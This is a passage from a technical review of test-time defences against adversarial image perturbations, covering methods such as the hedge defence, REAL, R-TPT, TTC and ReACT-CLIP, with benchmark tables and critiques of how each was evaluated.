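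These two attacks follow from the algorithm, but nobody seems to have tested them. They would take little effort to run, because the attacker needs only an ordinary attack on the detector with a different stopping point, and no gradients through the blur or crop. A defence that flagged the image for review instead of inverting the label would avoid this mistake.

### The follow-up

No revised version or independent evaluation of TRIM seems to have appeared. The 2026 follow-up from Zhang and colleagues does not cite TRIM or compare against it. Its method is not training-free, because it replaces the inversion with a small classifier trained on top of the detector's frozen feature extractor. The classifier learns to recognise four classes: clean real, clean fake, attacked real and attacked fake.

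The new network must handle the same two kinds of attack as TRIM's entropy band. With CNNSpot, training only on attacks that maximise the loss gave an accuracy of 95.9% under PGD and 58.7% under C&W. Training only on attacks that stop near the boundary gave 35.5% under PGD and 87.9% under C&W. An equal mixture gave 83.5% and 71.9%, so handling both kinds meant losing some accuracy on each.

On ProGAN, the new method scored between 59% and 65% under AutoAttack across six detectors. Three of these also appear in the TRIM paper. The new method scored 60.9% on CNNSpot, 61.3% on UnivFD and 59.4% on NPR, compared with published TRIM results of 90.7%, 87.6% and 95.7%. The test conditions evidently differed, since the undefended CNNSpot kept 21.1% accuracy under PGD in the follow-up and 0% in the TRIM paper, so these results don't establish that TRIM is better.

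In several cases, detectors were again more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. For example, with the new method, UnivFD trained on ProGAN and tested on Stable Diffusion images correctly classified 68.1% of clean images and 80.1% of PGD-attacked images. The follow-up attributes this to patterns that carry over between generators. But a network that has learned to recognise "attacked fake" can also use the direction in which the attacker pushed the image, so the attack may reveal the true label here as well.

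The follow-up paper makes more cautious claims about informed attackers than the TRIM paper, which calls TRIM highly robust under adaptive attacks. It says that a strong adaptive attack with access to the gradients can move an image's features into the region occupied by clean images of the target class, where the new method can no longer distinguish the attacked image from clean ones.

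## How can a wrong label be corrected when there are many classes?

TRIM corrects a wrong label by inverting it, which only works with two classes. Suppose a ten-class classifier calls a photograph of a dog a cat. If the attack stopped at the decision boundary, as C&W does at kappa 0, "dog" is probably the runner-up. But an untargeted PGD attack keeps lowering the probability of "dog", which can end up behind several other classes. Most correction methods therefore change the image slightly and classify it again. Others pool the predictions for several altered copies.

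### Attacking the image again

The simplest way to move the image is to attack it a second time. In *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026), a separate detector first flags the image. The defender then adjusts the image along the gradient that lowers the classifier's confidence in its current label until the label changes, and outputs the new label. This requires no training beyond what the detector needs.

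An attack with a small perturbation leaves the image just across the decision boundary from the correct class, so a tiny step back should undo the attack. If the classifier is linear near that boundary and only these two classes matter, the gradient points toward the correct class.

Morimoto and colleagues tested the method with seven untargeted attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using only images that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack. Attacking the images a second time restored the right label for at least 91% of them in every combination of dataset and attack. In a test on spoken commands, it restored the right label for at least 97% of the clips.

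The second perturbation worked even when it didn't reverse the original attack. LocalSearch, a black-box attack that changes a few pixels at a time, moved CIFAR-10 images by an average L2 distance of 5.76. The second perturbation was almost at right angles to the first but still recovered 91% of the labels. Morimoto and colleagues suggest that such images lie in a small pocket of the wrong class that extends into the region of the right one, so most directions out of the pocket lead back to the right label.

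However, most of the gradient attacks in this test changed the images very little. BIM changed CIFAR-10 images by an average L2 distance of 0.27, whereas changing every pixel value by 8/255 gives a distance of 1.74. The second attack then had to move those images by only about 0.001. The results therefore provide little evidence about PGD attacks that use their whole budget to move an image far into the region of a wrong class.

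After a targeted attack, the right class may not be the one nearest to the adversarial input. The table shows the share of labels that a second attack with FGSM corrected, by the target class's rank in the original prediction. HopSkipJump is a black-box attack that uses only the model's predicted labels.

| First attack | CIFAR-10, 2nd-ranked target | CIFAR-10, 5th-ranked target | ImageNet, 2nd-ranked target | ImageNet, 5th-ranked target |
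|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.7% | 12.2% | 91.7% | 15.6% |
| BIM | 99.7% | 85.6% | 99.7% | 89.1% |
| C&W | 99.7% | 87.7% | 97.2% | 83.3% |
| HopSkipJump | 99.7% | 86.3% | 72.8% | 51.7% |

FGSM takes one large step, which can carry the image into a region that doesn't border the correct class. The second attack then crosses into a third class and stops. Even when the two regions do touch, the second attack can fail if the gradient points towards another neighbouring class.

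The method also depends heavily on its detector. If the detector flags a correctly labelled clean image, the second attack makes the label wrong, because it stops only when the label changes. Morimoto and colleagues combined the method with a detector that measures how easily an attack can change an image's label. In one setting on CIFAR-10, the combined system gave the right label to 90.4% of attacked images but only 85.7% of clean ones.

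They compared their method with a vote over 25 noisy copies of each image, adapted from a defence for text classifiers. On CIFAR-10, with noise of L2 size 1, the vote recovered 81.8% of C&W images but only 17.0% of LocalSearch images. With noise of size 10, it recovered at most about 15% of images for any attack, although this noise size worked well on ImageNet for every attack except LocalSearch. ImageNet images have about 49 times as many pixel values, so noise of the same total size changes each value much less.

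The comparison leaves out the alternative that needs the least computation, which is to output the second-ranked label. For an image barely past a boundary, that label is probably the one the second attack finds.

### The hedge defence

Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, also attack the received image, but they attack every class at once. They call this the hedge defence, after investors who limit their risk by holding opposing assets. It needs no detector and treats all images alike:

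1. Add random noise of up to 8/255 to the image.
2. Compute the classification loss −log pₖ for every class k and add up the results.
3. Move each pixel value by 4/255 in the direction that raises this sum, and clip the image so that it stays within 8/255 of the one received.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been 20 moves, then output the label of the final image.

Raising the summed loss is the same as moving the prediction p away from the uniform distribution u. With K classes, the KL divergence from u to p is

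KL(u‖p) = Σₖ (1/K) log((1/K) / pₖ) = −log K − (1/K) Σₖ log pₖ

Multiplying by K and rearranging gives

Σₖ −log pₖ = K · KL(u‖p) + K log K

The last term is constant, so whatever maximises the summed loss also maximises the KL divergence. For the prediction (0.90, 0.08, 0.02), the KL divergence is 1.08 and the summed loss is 3 × 1.08 + 3 log 3 = 6.54.

Maximising KL(u‖p) differs slightly from minimising entropy, which is equivalent to maximising the reverse divergence, KL(p‖u). KL(p‖u) cannot exceed log K, whereas KL(u‖p) grows without limit as any class's probability approaches zero. For example, KL(u‖p) is 0.93 for (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) but 2.20 for (0.4999, 0.4999, 0.0002), although the second prediction is undecided between two classes and has the higher entropy.

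### Why should attacking every class help the right one?

Wu and colleagues argue that adversarial training makes the loss of the right class less sensitive to small changes in the image. When the defence attacks all classes with the same steps, the loss of the wrong class should therefore rise most. As evidence, they measured images that the defence had corrected and found that the loss of the right class was generally less sensitive than that of the wrong class.

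The paper's two-class linear example doesn't match its algorithm. In the example, the defence lowers the sum of two separate class scores, but the algorithm uses softmax losses, which depend only on the margin m between the scores. For two classes, the summed loss is m + 2 ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which is lowest at the decision boundary and rises on both sides. If the label is wrong, a small step that increases this loss therefore makes the model more certain of the wrong label.

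With more classes, the step can correct a wrong label. The gradient of the summed loss weights the gradient of each logit by K pₖ − 1, so the step tends to raise the logit of any class whose probability is above 1/K. If a ten-class prediction gives the wrong class 0.45 and the right class 0.40, the step tends to raise both logits, and may raise the right one more. If the wrong class has 0.99, the step tends to raise only that class's logit. This suggests that the hedge defence should work best against attacks that stop near a decision boundary, or on classifiers whose inputs are hard to push far past one.

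The CIFAR-10 results fit this expectation. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The robust network is the best adversarially trained network in the main results, and the TRADES network is an older one.

| Network | Attack | No defence | Random noise only | Hedge defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | AutoAttack | 66.2 | 67.8 | 72.7 |
| Robust | Square | 71.8 | 77.6 | 83.3 |
| TRADES | PGD | 55.8 | 56.0 | 59.0 |
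| TRADES | C&W | 54.5 | 58.7 | 70.0 |
| Ordinary | PGD | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary | FAB | 0.0 | 84.4 | 84.3 |

On the ordinary network, the hedge defence did no better than random noise. Noise alone undid most FAB attacks, which minimise the change to the image, but neither method recovered any images attacked with PGD. The defence is training-free because it changes no weights, but it helps only if the network has already been adversarially trained.

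Wu and colleagues also counted an image as misclassified if any of nine attacks fooled the classifier. By this measure, the hedge defence raised the robust network's accuracy from 66.2% to 68.6%, a much smaller gain than in the table. They made all these attacks against the network without the defence, which they applied afterwards.

Wu and colleagues assume that attacked images usually get low-confidence predictions, whereas Ma and colleagues report that their entropy is unusually low. The difference probably comes from the networks. An attack limited to 8/255 can push an image far past the decision boundary of an ordinary classifier, but often only just across that of an adversarially trained one.

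### Changing the classifier as well as the image

Dent, the defence in *Fighting Gradients with Gradients* (2021), minimises entropy directly. For each batch of test images, it adjusts some parameters of the model and of a transformation applied to the input, so it is not training-free in the strict sense.

Lowering entropy cannot by itself correct a wrong label, and tends to make the model more certain of it. Dent instead tries to disrupt the attack while it is under way. Each time the attacker updates the perturbation, Dent updates its parameters and moves the predictions away from the decision boundary the attacker wants to cross. An attacker who uses a fixed copy of the model doesn't face these updates while preparing an image.

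### A trained companion beside a frozen classifier

Other defences train an autoencoder to rebuild the image before classification. MagNet, which Meng and Chen introduced in 2017, uses one or more autoencoders to detect attacked images and others to rebuild, or "reform", images. It trains all of these autoencoders to reproduce the pixels of clean images.

Vacanti and Van Looveren (2020), in *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions*, see a flaw in that goal. An autoencoder that copies its input faithfully may copy the adversarial perturbation too. They keep the classifier M frozen and train the autoencoder A to minimise

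KL(M(x)‖M(A(x)))

The rebuilt image A(x) only has to produce the same prediction as the original x, and it may look like noise to a person. The autoencoder moves the image to a different place in pixel space, where a perturbation designed for the original place will hopefully lose its effect. Training needs clean images but no labels or examples of attacks.

At test time, the same KL divergence is the detection score. The defence keeps the classifier's original label if the score is below a threshold, and otherwise outputs the classifier's label for A(x). The defender can set the threshold using only clean images, as with the flip test from Bahat and colleagues, but here the transformation is learned.

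On MNIST, C&W reduced the classifier's accuracy from 99.3% to 0.6%, and this defence brought it back to 99.3%. An otherwise similar defence that used pixel error instead of the KL loss reached 98.9%. Under FGSM with a budget of 0.3, the two defences reached 96.1% and 98.2% for pixel error and KL respectively, so the KL loss helped, but MNIST left little room for improvement. These attackers knew the classifier but not the defence. Vacanti and Van Looveren say that their method can still detect attacks made with full knowledge of both, which is a weaker claim than being able to correct them.

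The training goal does not guarantee correction, because an autoencoder that matched predictions perfectly on every possible input would also reproduce the wrong labels of attacked images. The defence works because the autoencoder was trained only on clean images and fails to match predictions on attacked ones. An attacker who can compute gradients through both networks can look for perturbations where the predictions still match, which would preserve the wrong label.

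### What stronger attacks found

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-tested nine defences, not including Dent, that run an optimisation or another iterative process for each input. Some alter the image, as the hedge defence does, and others alter the model's parameters or internal activations.

Such defences are hard to attack because their output comes from many small steps, some of them random or without a useful gradient. Attackers can use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the defence normally but computes gradients through a simpler function, often one that leaves the image unchanged. They can also use expectation over transformation (EoT), which averages the gradients from several random runs.

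The table covers five of the nine defences, tested on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. SOAP and the method from Mao and colleagues adjust the image to reduce the loss on a self-supervised task, which needs no labels. The anti-adversary defence makes the classifier more confident in its current label. ADP removes noise from the image with a separately trained generative model.

| Defence | Robust accuracy first reported | Croce and colleagues' result | Same model without the defence | Computing time compared with the bare model |
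|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| SOAP | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Mao and colleagues | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Anti-adversary | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| ADP | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

Croce and colleagues tested the hedge defence on three adversarially trained networks. They used BPDA and EoT to attack a version shortened to five steps, then tried the resulting images on the full 20-step version. When the attack ignored the defence, the defence appeared to raise accuracy by 2.9, 6.3 and 9.1 percentage points. Under the stronger test, accuracy went from 63.0% to 61.0% on the first network, stayed at 59.2% on the second, and went from 45.0% to 45.2% on the third. The drop on the first network is 20 images out of 1,000, so these results are better evidence that the defence adds nothing than that it does harm.

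The anti-adversary defence raises the confidence of whichever label the classifier already prefers. This isn't enough to correct a wrong label, because it leaves the decision boundary where it was. It mainly flattens the loss and hinders attacks that rely on gradients or scores. Croce and colleagues therefore tested it with RayS, an attack that needs only the predicted label, and accuracy was the same with and without the defence.

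The 2022 paper concludes that none of the nine defences significantly improves on static ones. Four of them, including the hedge defence and the method from Mao and colleagues, slightly weakened an already robust model. ADP raised an ordinary classifier's accuracy under attack from 0.0% to 33.7%, but an adversarially trained network does better without extra computation per image.

Several of the original tests had failed because AutoAttack, by default, returns the unaltered image when it can't fool the undefended model. Researchers who passed its output to the defended system were partly testing on clean images. AutoAttack also doesn't increase the model's confidence in a wrong label once it has found one, so a slight change to the image may restore the correct label.

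### REAL: raising entropy, then lowering it

REAL, the defence from Ma and colleagues, appeared three years after this evaluation and builds on SOAP. It is based on the finding that many attacks produce confident wrong predictions, which have low entropy. Lowering the entropy further would keep the wrong label, so REAL first raises it to move the image back towards the decision boundary, then lowers it.

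Entropy does not indicate which side of the boundary is right, so REAL needs the self-supervised task from SOAP. The network learns this task together with classification. In one version, it learns to reconstruct the image. In another, called label consistency, it learns to give the same prediction for two transformed copies. The transformation tests use disagreement between copies to detect an attack, whereas SOAP changes the image to make the predictions agree better.

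Let L be the loss on the self-supervised task, H the prediction entropy, and V that entropy as a share of its maximum. An image with low L and low H keeps its label. For any other image, REAL proceeds in rounds:

1. Change the image to reduce L − β₁H, where β₁ = α(1 − V)². This raises the entropy.
2. Change the result to reduce L + β₂H, where β₂ = αV². This lowers it again.
3. Stop if L and H are both low, or if L is low and the label has changed. Otherwise start another round, up to a maximum of five.

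The weights depend on V because Ma and colleagues treat low entropy as a sign of a strong attack. With α set to 0.25, as they chose, an attacked image with a V of 0.02 has a β₁ of 0.24, close to the maximum, while one with a V of 0.7 has a β₁ of only 0.02. If V is 0.7 after the first stage, β₂ is 0.12.

This weighting may do little for the most confident errors, because the entropy curve is almost flat there. With two classes and a margin of 20, one extra unit of margin changes the entropy by about 0.00000004 nats at most, which even the maximum weight of 0.25 can't offset. The self-supervised loss probably has to move such an image before the entropy term has any effect.

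### Where REAL's gains come from

Ma and colleagues added REAL to SOAP on four datasets, including TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. The table gives percentage accuracy without and with REAL. The MNIST results use reconstruction and the others use label consistency.

| Dataset and network | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Lowest of seven attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 97.6 → 97.4 | 61.9 → 96.8 | 55.6 → 91.6 | 55.6 → 91.6 |
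| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 84.1 → 78.8 | 51.4 → 62.4 | 70.4 → 70.5 | 51.0 → 58.3 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 91.9 → 91.0 | 53.6 → 58.6 | 64.3 → 66.1 | 53.6 → 58.6 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 52.9 → 44.3 | 27.6 → 35.5 | 45.1 → 43.7 | 22.9 → 30.5 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 42.0 → 30.9 | 5.7 → 13.4 | 12.9 → 21.1 | 5.7 → 13.4 |

REAL helps most against PGD and FGSM, where the low-entropy pattern is clearest. The last column shows the lowest average accuracy under any single attack. This overstates worst-case accuracy, because an attacker who could try all seven attacks on each image would fool the model more often.

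Ma and colleagues also tested the components alone and in combination, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with label consistency. The entropy steps alone reduced clean accuracy from 86.4% to 44.7% and gave only 23.5% accuracy under PGD. The self-supervised loss alone gave 51.4% under PGD, and adding the entropy steps raised this to 54.4%. Repeating the process with the stopping rule produced a larger gain, to 61.2%, and the attack-dependent weights added about one point more.

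With reconstruction as the task, adding the entropy steps lowered accuracy under PGD from 17.3% to 12.6%, and the repeated rounds then raised it to 31.8%. The experiment has no version that repeats the self-supervised correction without the entropy steps, so some of the improvement credited to REAL may come from correcting the image several times.

REAL also works with other correction methods. On CIFAR-10, it raised the lowest accuracy of the method from Mao and colleagues from 16.0% to 29.8%, but lowered clean accuracy from 74.9% to 64.9%. With ADP on a ResNet-18, it raised the lowest accuracy from 76.1% to 92.1%, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. But Croce and colleagues measured only 33.7% for ADP alone, so the attacks used to test REAL were evidently much weaker than theirs.

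### Do the later methods meet the 2022 recommendations?

Croce and colleagues recommend several tests for this kind of defence. Evaluators should generate strong attacks against the bare model and try them on the defended one, including the perturbed inputs that failed to fool the bare model. They should use black-box attacks to check that the defended system is more robust than the bare model, and run white-box attacks on the whole defence, with BPDA or EoT where necessary. They should also design an attack for the particular defence and confirm that it beats attacks that ignore the defence.

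Ma and colleagues did part of this by attacking REAL with BPDA, using the method and settings that had broken SOAP. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| System | ResNet-18 | WideResNet |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4.0% | 17.2% |
| SOAP | 3.6% | 11.3% |
| SOAP with REAL | 18.7% | 20.5% |

REAL clearly improves on SOAP here, but it gains only 3.3 percentage points over the undefended WideResNet. Both gains are uncertain because the attack was weaker than it could have been. It left one undefended network with 17.2% accuracy, whereas ordinary PGD reduced both to 0.0% in the paper's main experiments. For comparison, a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES kept 49.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget.

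Ma and colleagues partly attribute REAL's resistance to its two entropy stages, which they say make the gradient direction harder for attackers to identify. This could hinder gradient-based attacks, but it doesn't show that adversarial examples are rarer. In their main results on the ResNet-18, one-step FGSM did more damage than PGD, with accuracy at 58.3% under FGSM and 62.4% under PGD. Croce and colleagues treat this pattern as a warning sign, because PGD can take many smaller steps within the same budget and should do at least as well.

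Ma and colleagues designed another attack that raises the classification loss and the entropy while lowering the self-supervised loss. Its success depended on the weight given to the entropy. They count this dependence in REAL's favour, but an attacker who knows the defence can try several weights and keep whichever works best.

Morimoto and colleagues tested a wide range of attacks, including black-box ones, but all targeted the classifier alone, without accounting for the second attack. An attacker who knew about it would choose a wrong class that doesn't border the right one, or stop at a point where the easiest way out of the wrong class leads to a third class. The failures against FGSM with a fifth-ranked target suggest that such points are not hard to find, although the attacker would also have to get past the detector.

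## Do these methods protect models that match images to text?

CLIP can classify images into categories that nobody trained it to recognise, because the user supplies the category names as text. It consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Training on 400 million pairs of images and captions taught the two encoders to give matching pairs similar vectors, called embeddings. Classification then takes four steps:

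1. The user writes a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a dog".
2. The text encoder turns each prompt into an embedding, and the image encoder does the same for the photograph.
3. CLIP computes the cosine similarity between the photograph and each prompt, which is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings.
4. Softmax turns the similarities into probabilities, usually at a temperature of 0.01.

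The low temperature magnifies small differences in similarity. Similarities of 0.30, 0.26 and 0.22 become logits of 30, 26 and 22, and the first class gets a probability of 98%. An attack that changes two similarities by a few hundredths can therefore produce a confident wrong label.

### Why defenders avoid retraining CLIP

Few organisations can afford to train a model like CLIP, so most use one of a few public versions. An attacker can download the same version and use it to prepare adversarial examples.

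Adversarial training can make CLIP more robust, but it damages the general knowledge that makes the model useful. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) reports results for a version adversarially fine-tuned on a single dataset with a method called TeCoA. On that dataset, clean accuracy rose from 57.6% to 70.9%. On 16 other datasets, it fell from an average of 61.5% to 40.3%, and robust accuracy at a budget of 1/255 was 26.5%. A defence that leaves the encoders unchanged avoids this loss and can be removed at any time.

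### Test-time prompt tuning and the KL term

Test-time prompt tuning (TPT) adjusts the text prompt separately for each image. It was originally meant to improve accuracy on unusual but unattacked images. TPT makes many altered copies, or views, of the image and keeps those with the lowest prediction entropy. It then changes the prompt's embedding vectors to minimise the entropy of the average prediction across these views, and classifies the original image with the new prompt.

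Both parts of this procedure work poorly under attack. Many attacks produce confident predictions, so selecting low-entropy views tends to keep the attacked original. By the averaging identity, minimising the entropy of the average also minimises each view's KL divergence from that average, which pulls the views' predictions together even when one view contains the attack.

Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *R-TPT*, drop the KL term and minimise only the average entropy of the individual views. Take an attacked photograph of a dog, with "dog" and "cat" as the only classes:

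| View | Probability of dog | Entropy | KL divergence from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, still carrying the attack | 0.02 | 0.098 | 0.487 |
| First altered copy | 0.70 | 0.611 | 0.138 |
| Second altered copy | 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.052 |
| Average of the three | 0.44 | 0.461 | 0.225 |

The averaged prediction has an entropy of 0.686, the sum of the two figures in the last row. This prediction slightly favours "cat", so a small step that lowers its entropy makes "cat" more likely. TPT therefore pushes all three views towards "cat", including the two whose predictions were correct.

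R-TPT pushes each view further towards the label the model already gives it. All views share one prompt, so views with different labels pull that prompt in opposite directions. If the tuning changes the margin by the same amount in every view, the slopes of the three entropies determine which way the prompt moves. The two copies contribute 0.178 and 0.097 towards "dog", and the attacked original contributes 0.076 towards "cat", so the prompt moves in favour of "dog". The original has little influence because its entropy is already close to zero, where the curve is nearly flat. But if the model had also labelled most of the copies "cat", R-TPT would have strengthened the wrong label.

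R-TPT then averages the predictions of all views, giving more weight to reliable ones. A view's reliability is the average cosine similarity between its image embedding and those of its nearest neighbours among the other views. Suppose the two copies have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.5 to the original. If only the nearest neighbour counts, the copies each have a reliability of 0.9 and the original has 0.5. Sheng and colleagues convert reliabilities to weights with softmax, and report that the attacked view's weight is close to zero. This requires a low temperature. At a temperature of 1, the original has a weight of 0.25, and the weighted average of the probabilities before tuning still favours "cat" by 0.51 to 0.49. At 0.1, the original's weight is 0.009 and the prediction changes to "dog", with a probability of 0.64.

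Only the weighted averaging in R-TPT is training-free. R-TPT keeps both encoders frozen, but it takes one gradient step on the prompt for each image, starting from "a photo of a" each time. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026), an overview, also excludes methods that tune the prompt this way from the training-free group.

### Where R-TPT's robustness comes from

Sheng and colleagues tested R-TPT on ImageNet and eight specialised datasets, including ones of pets, flowers, cars, textures and satellite images. They attacked plain CLIP with PGD, using 7 steps for the ResNet-50 version and 100 for the two transformer versions, ViT-B/16 and the larger ViT-L/14. They did not adapt the attacks to the defence. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, in per cent.

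| CLIP version, data and budget | No defence | TPT | Unweighted average of views | R-TPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, eight datasets, 1/255 | 53.2 / 2.4 | 55.2 / 3.6 | 50.6 / 41.3 | 53.7 / 45.8 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, 1/255 | 58.2 / 0.1 | 60.7 / 0.3 | 58.0 / 40.1 | 60.9 / 47.7 |
| ViT-B/16, eight datasets, 4/255 | 61.4 / 3.0 | 62.2 / 2.9 | 58.4 / 33.7 | 61.1 / 41.2 |
| ViT-L/14, eight datasets, 4/255 | 69.1 / 3.8 | 69.7 / 4.0 | 66.6 / 44.8 | 68.4 / 51.4 |

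The attack evidently failed on the dataset of aircraft photographs, where every method's robust accuracy equals its clean accuracy. When Xing and colleagues attacked CLIP on the same dataset, accuracy fell to zero. Leaving this dataset out lowers the undefended ViT-B/16's robust accuracy to 0.0%. The failed attack didn't inflate R-TPT's robust accuracy, which rises from 41.2% to 43.7% without the aircraft, because aircraft are hard to classify even without an attack.

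Most of the gain comes from averaging the views, which involves no tuning. Sheng and colleagues found that prompt tuning raised the robust accuracy of a weighted average from 44.3% to 45.8% with ResNet-50, but they didn't compare TPT's objective with their own under the same weighting. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) made that comparison in *Beyond False Stability* on the same eight datasets at 4/255, using a ViT-L/14 trained on a different collection of images.

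| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted average | 74.4% | 55.1% |
| Weighted average | 75.4% | 61.6% |
| Weighted average, TPT's objective | 75.8% | 61.1% |
| Weighted average, R-TPT's objective | 75.7% | 61.9% |

Dropping the KL term gained 0.8 percentage points over TPT's objective. Tuning with R-TPT's objective gained only 0.4 points over no tuning, so a defender could skip the tuning and lose almost nothing on these datasets. The argument about the KL term may be right about the direction of the gradient, but a single step on the prompt does little when the attack has moved the image embedding far.

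Malik, Naseer and Khan also tried adding strong random noise, up to 48/255 per pixel value, to every image. This raised robust accuracy from 0.01% to 60.5%, nearly as high as with R-TPT, but lowered clean accuracy from 76.1% to about 65.5%. Because adding random noise once undoes most of these attacks, robust accuracy of around 60% on this test is weak evidence for any particular defence. R-TPT's main advantage over noise here is that it preserves clean accuracy.

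On an RTX 3090 graphics card, R-TPT took 0.58 seconds per image with 64 views and 0.20 seconds with 16. Using 16 views lowered robust accuracy only from 41.0% to 40.0%. *SS-TPT* (2026) describes a successor that also scores the quality of the views and is designed to work with few of them.

### Counterattacks on the image embedding

Xing and colleagues' test-time counterattack (TTC) changes the image and ignores the output probabilities. They noticed that slight noise moves the embeddings of attacked images less than those of clean ones, which they call false stability. The defence tries to push such images out of the region where the attack left them:

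1. Add random noise of up to 4/255 to the image and measure how far the embedding moves, as a share of its original length.
2. If it moves by at least 20%, classify the noisy image and stop.
3. Otherwise, use PGD to find a change of up to 4/255 that moves the embedding as far as possible from where it started.
4. Average the perturbations from the successive steps, with most of the weight on the last, and classify the resulting image.

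Like the hedge defence, TTC attacks the received image. But when Xing and colleagues adapted the hedge defence to ordinary CLIP, the defended model's robust accuracy was only 13.8% at a perturbation budget of 1/255.

Across 16 datasets, TTC raised robust accuracy against 10-step PGD at 1/255 from 2.7% to 39.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 61.5% to 59.8%. At 4/255, with five counterattack steps instead of two, robust accuracy rose from 0.1% to 20.6% and clean accuracy fell to 56.0%. The paper states that TTC needs extra computation but gives no timings.

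One dataset, made up of lymph-node tissue images with two possible labels, inflates the averages. CLIP gets 52.0% of the clean images right, about the same as guessing. TTC's robust accuracy on this dataset at 4/255 is 47.4%, which is also close to guessing but counts as a gain of 47 points. Without this dataset, the average robust accuracy at 4/255 is 18.8%.

The attacker in these tests knew CLIP's weights but not the defence. *FPT-Noise* (2025), a later counterattack method, makes the same assumption. Xing and colleagues describe how an attacker who knows the defence could approximate the counterattack by a single step and compute gradients through it, but they report no results for such an attack.

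### How the two methods fared in other people's tests

*Towards Fine-Grained Robustness* (2026) broadly confirms R-TPT's results against attacks of this kind. It reports a robust accuracy of 40.3% for its own method with ViT-B/32, 5.0 points above R-TPT. That puts R-TPT at about 35.3%, close to the 36.6% that Sheng and colleagues reported for this model on a slightly different set of datasets.

The ranking of R-TPT and TTC varies more between studies. In *Backdoor as Probe* (2026), R-TPT had a robust accuracy of 60.0% on ImageNet and 82.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 35.8% and 18.4% for TTC. R-TPT also beat the paper's own method by 28 points on CIFAR-10. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) likewise calls TTC's robustness limited under 100-step PGD, but criticises R-TPT for needing a lot of computation and memory. In tests by Malik, Naseer and Khan, however, TTC had higher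 robust accuracy than R-TPT (69.7% against 61.9%) but much lower clean accuracy (61.7% against 75.7%).

TTC's robust accuracy at 4/255 was over three times what Xing and colleagues had measured. The two measurements used different datasets, CLIP versions and noise in the test for false stability. TTC depends heavily on that test, because with the same threshold it can accept most attacked images on one model and counterattack most clean images on another. When Malik, Naseer and Khan removed the threshold and counterattacked every image, clean accuracy fell to 21.3%.

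### Using the output to decide when to intervene

Malik, Naseer and Khan propose a different test for when to intervene. They found that false stability reverses under stronger noise, which moves attacked embeddings much further than clean ones. Their test adds noise of up to 24/255, measures how far the embedding moves and runs the defence only if that distance exceeds a threshold. This requires one extra pass through the image encoder. Replacing TTC's original test with this one raised its clean accuracy from 61.7% to 73.2% and barely changed its robust accuracy. They chose the threshold on the same eight datasets they used to measure the gain, which makes the gain somewhat optimistic, but the test also helped on ImageNet. It doesn't work on adversarially trained versions of CLIP, where noise moves clean and attacked embeddings by similar amounts.

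Weak attacks are harder to distinguish from clean images in this way. Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, therefore add a test of the output probabilities. Their defence works as follows:

1. Measure how far the embedding moves under weak noise and under stronger noise. Let r be the increase from the first distance to the second, divided by the first.
2. Shift or rotate the image slightly, add a little blur and noise, and alter its colours. Let J be the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predictions before and after.
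3. If r + J is below 0.7, keep CLIP's original prediction.
4. Otherwise, make ten noisy copies, with more noise when r is larger, and average their embeddings. Move the original embedding towards this average and as far again beyond it, then classify the result.

Suppose a clean image and a weakly attacked one both have an r of 0.4. Defend-CLIP, an earlier method that uses r alone with a threshold of 0.35, would correct both. If J is 0.02 for the clean image and 0.35 for the attacked one, r + J is 0.42 for the clean image and 0.75 for the attacked one, so ReACT-CLIP corrects only the attacked image.

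Adding J raised the share of clean images that passed unchanged from 74.2% to 95.4%. It also raised the share of attacks at 1/255 that the defence caught from 85.2% to 93.2%. These figures cover only images that plain CLIP classified correctly. At 4/255 and above, r alone caught nearly every attack, and adding J lowered robust accuracy by about 0.7 points.

Malik and colleagues tested seven existing test-time defences against 10-step PGD attacks on 12 datasets, using ViT-B/32. The table gives the results for five of them in per cent. MAC is the counterattack method from *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, and AOM moves every embedding towards an average of noisy copies.

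| Defence | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5 | 3.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TTC | 62.6 | 32.4 | 23.3 | 9.7 | 5.5 |
| MAC | 66.1 | 23.7 | 33.3 | 19.0 | 8.8 |
| SS-TPT | 63.3 | 55.2 | 36.7 | 24.2 | 13.1 |
| AOM | 50.6 | 55.9 | 49.6 | 30.8 | 13.3 |
| Defend-CLIP | 62.7 | 47.4 | 46.9 | 28.1 | 10.6 |
| ReACT-CLIP | 65.4 | 58.5 | 61.0 | 59.9 | 59.8 |

ReACT-CLIP's lead at the larger attack budgets comes partly from calibration. Malik and colleagues set how much noise the defence adds using PGD images with budgets of up to 16/255, but ran the other defences with their recommended settings. The calibration images came from Caltech256, which is also one of the 12 test datasets. Malik and colleagues credit the adaptive noise level with the gain over Defend-CLIP at larger budgets. But ReACT-CLIP also moves the embedding further past the average than Defend-CLIP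 does, and the comparison apparently changes both at once.

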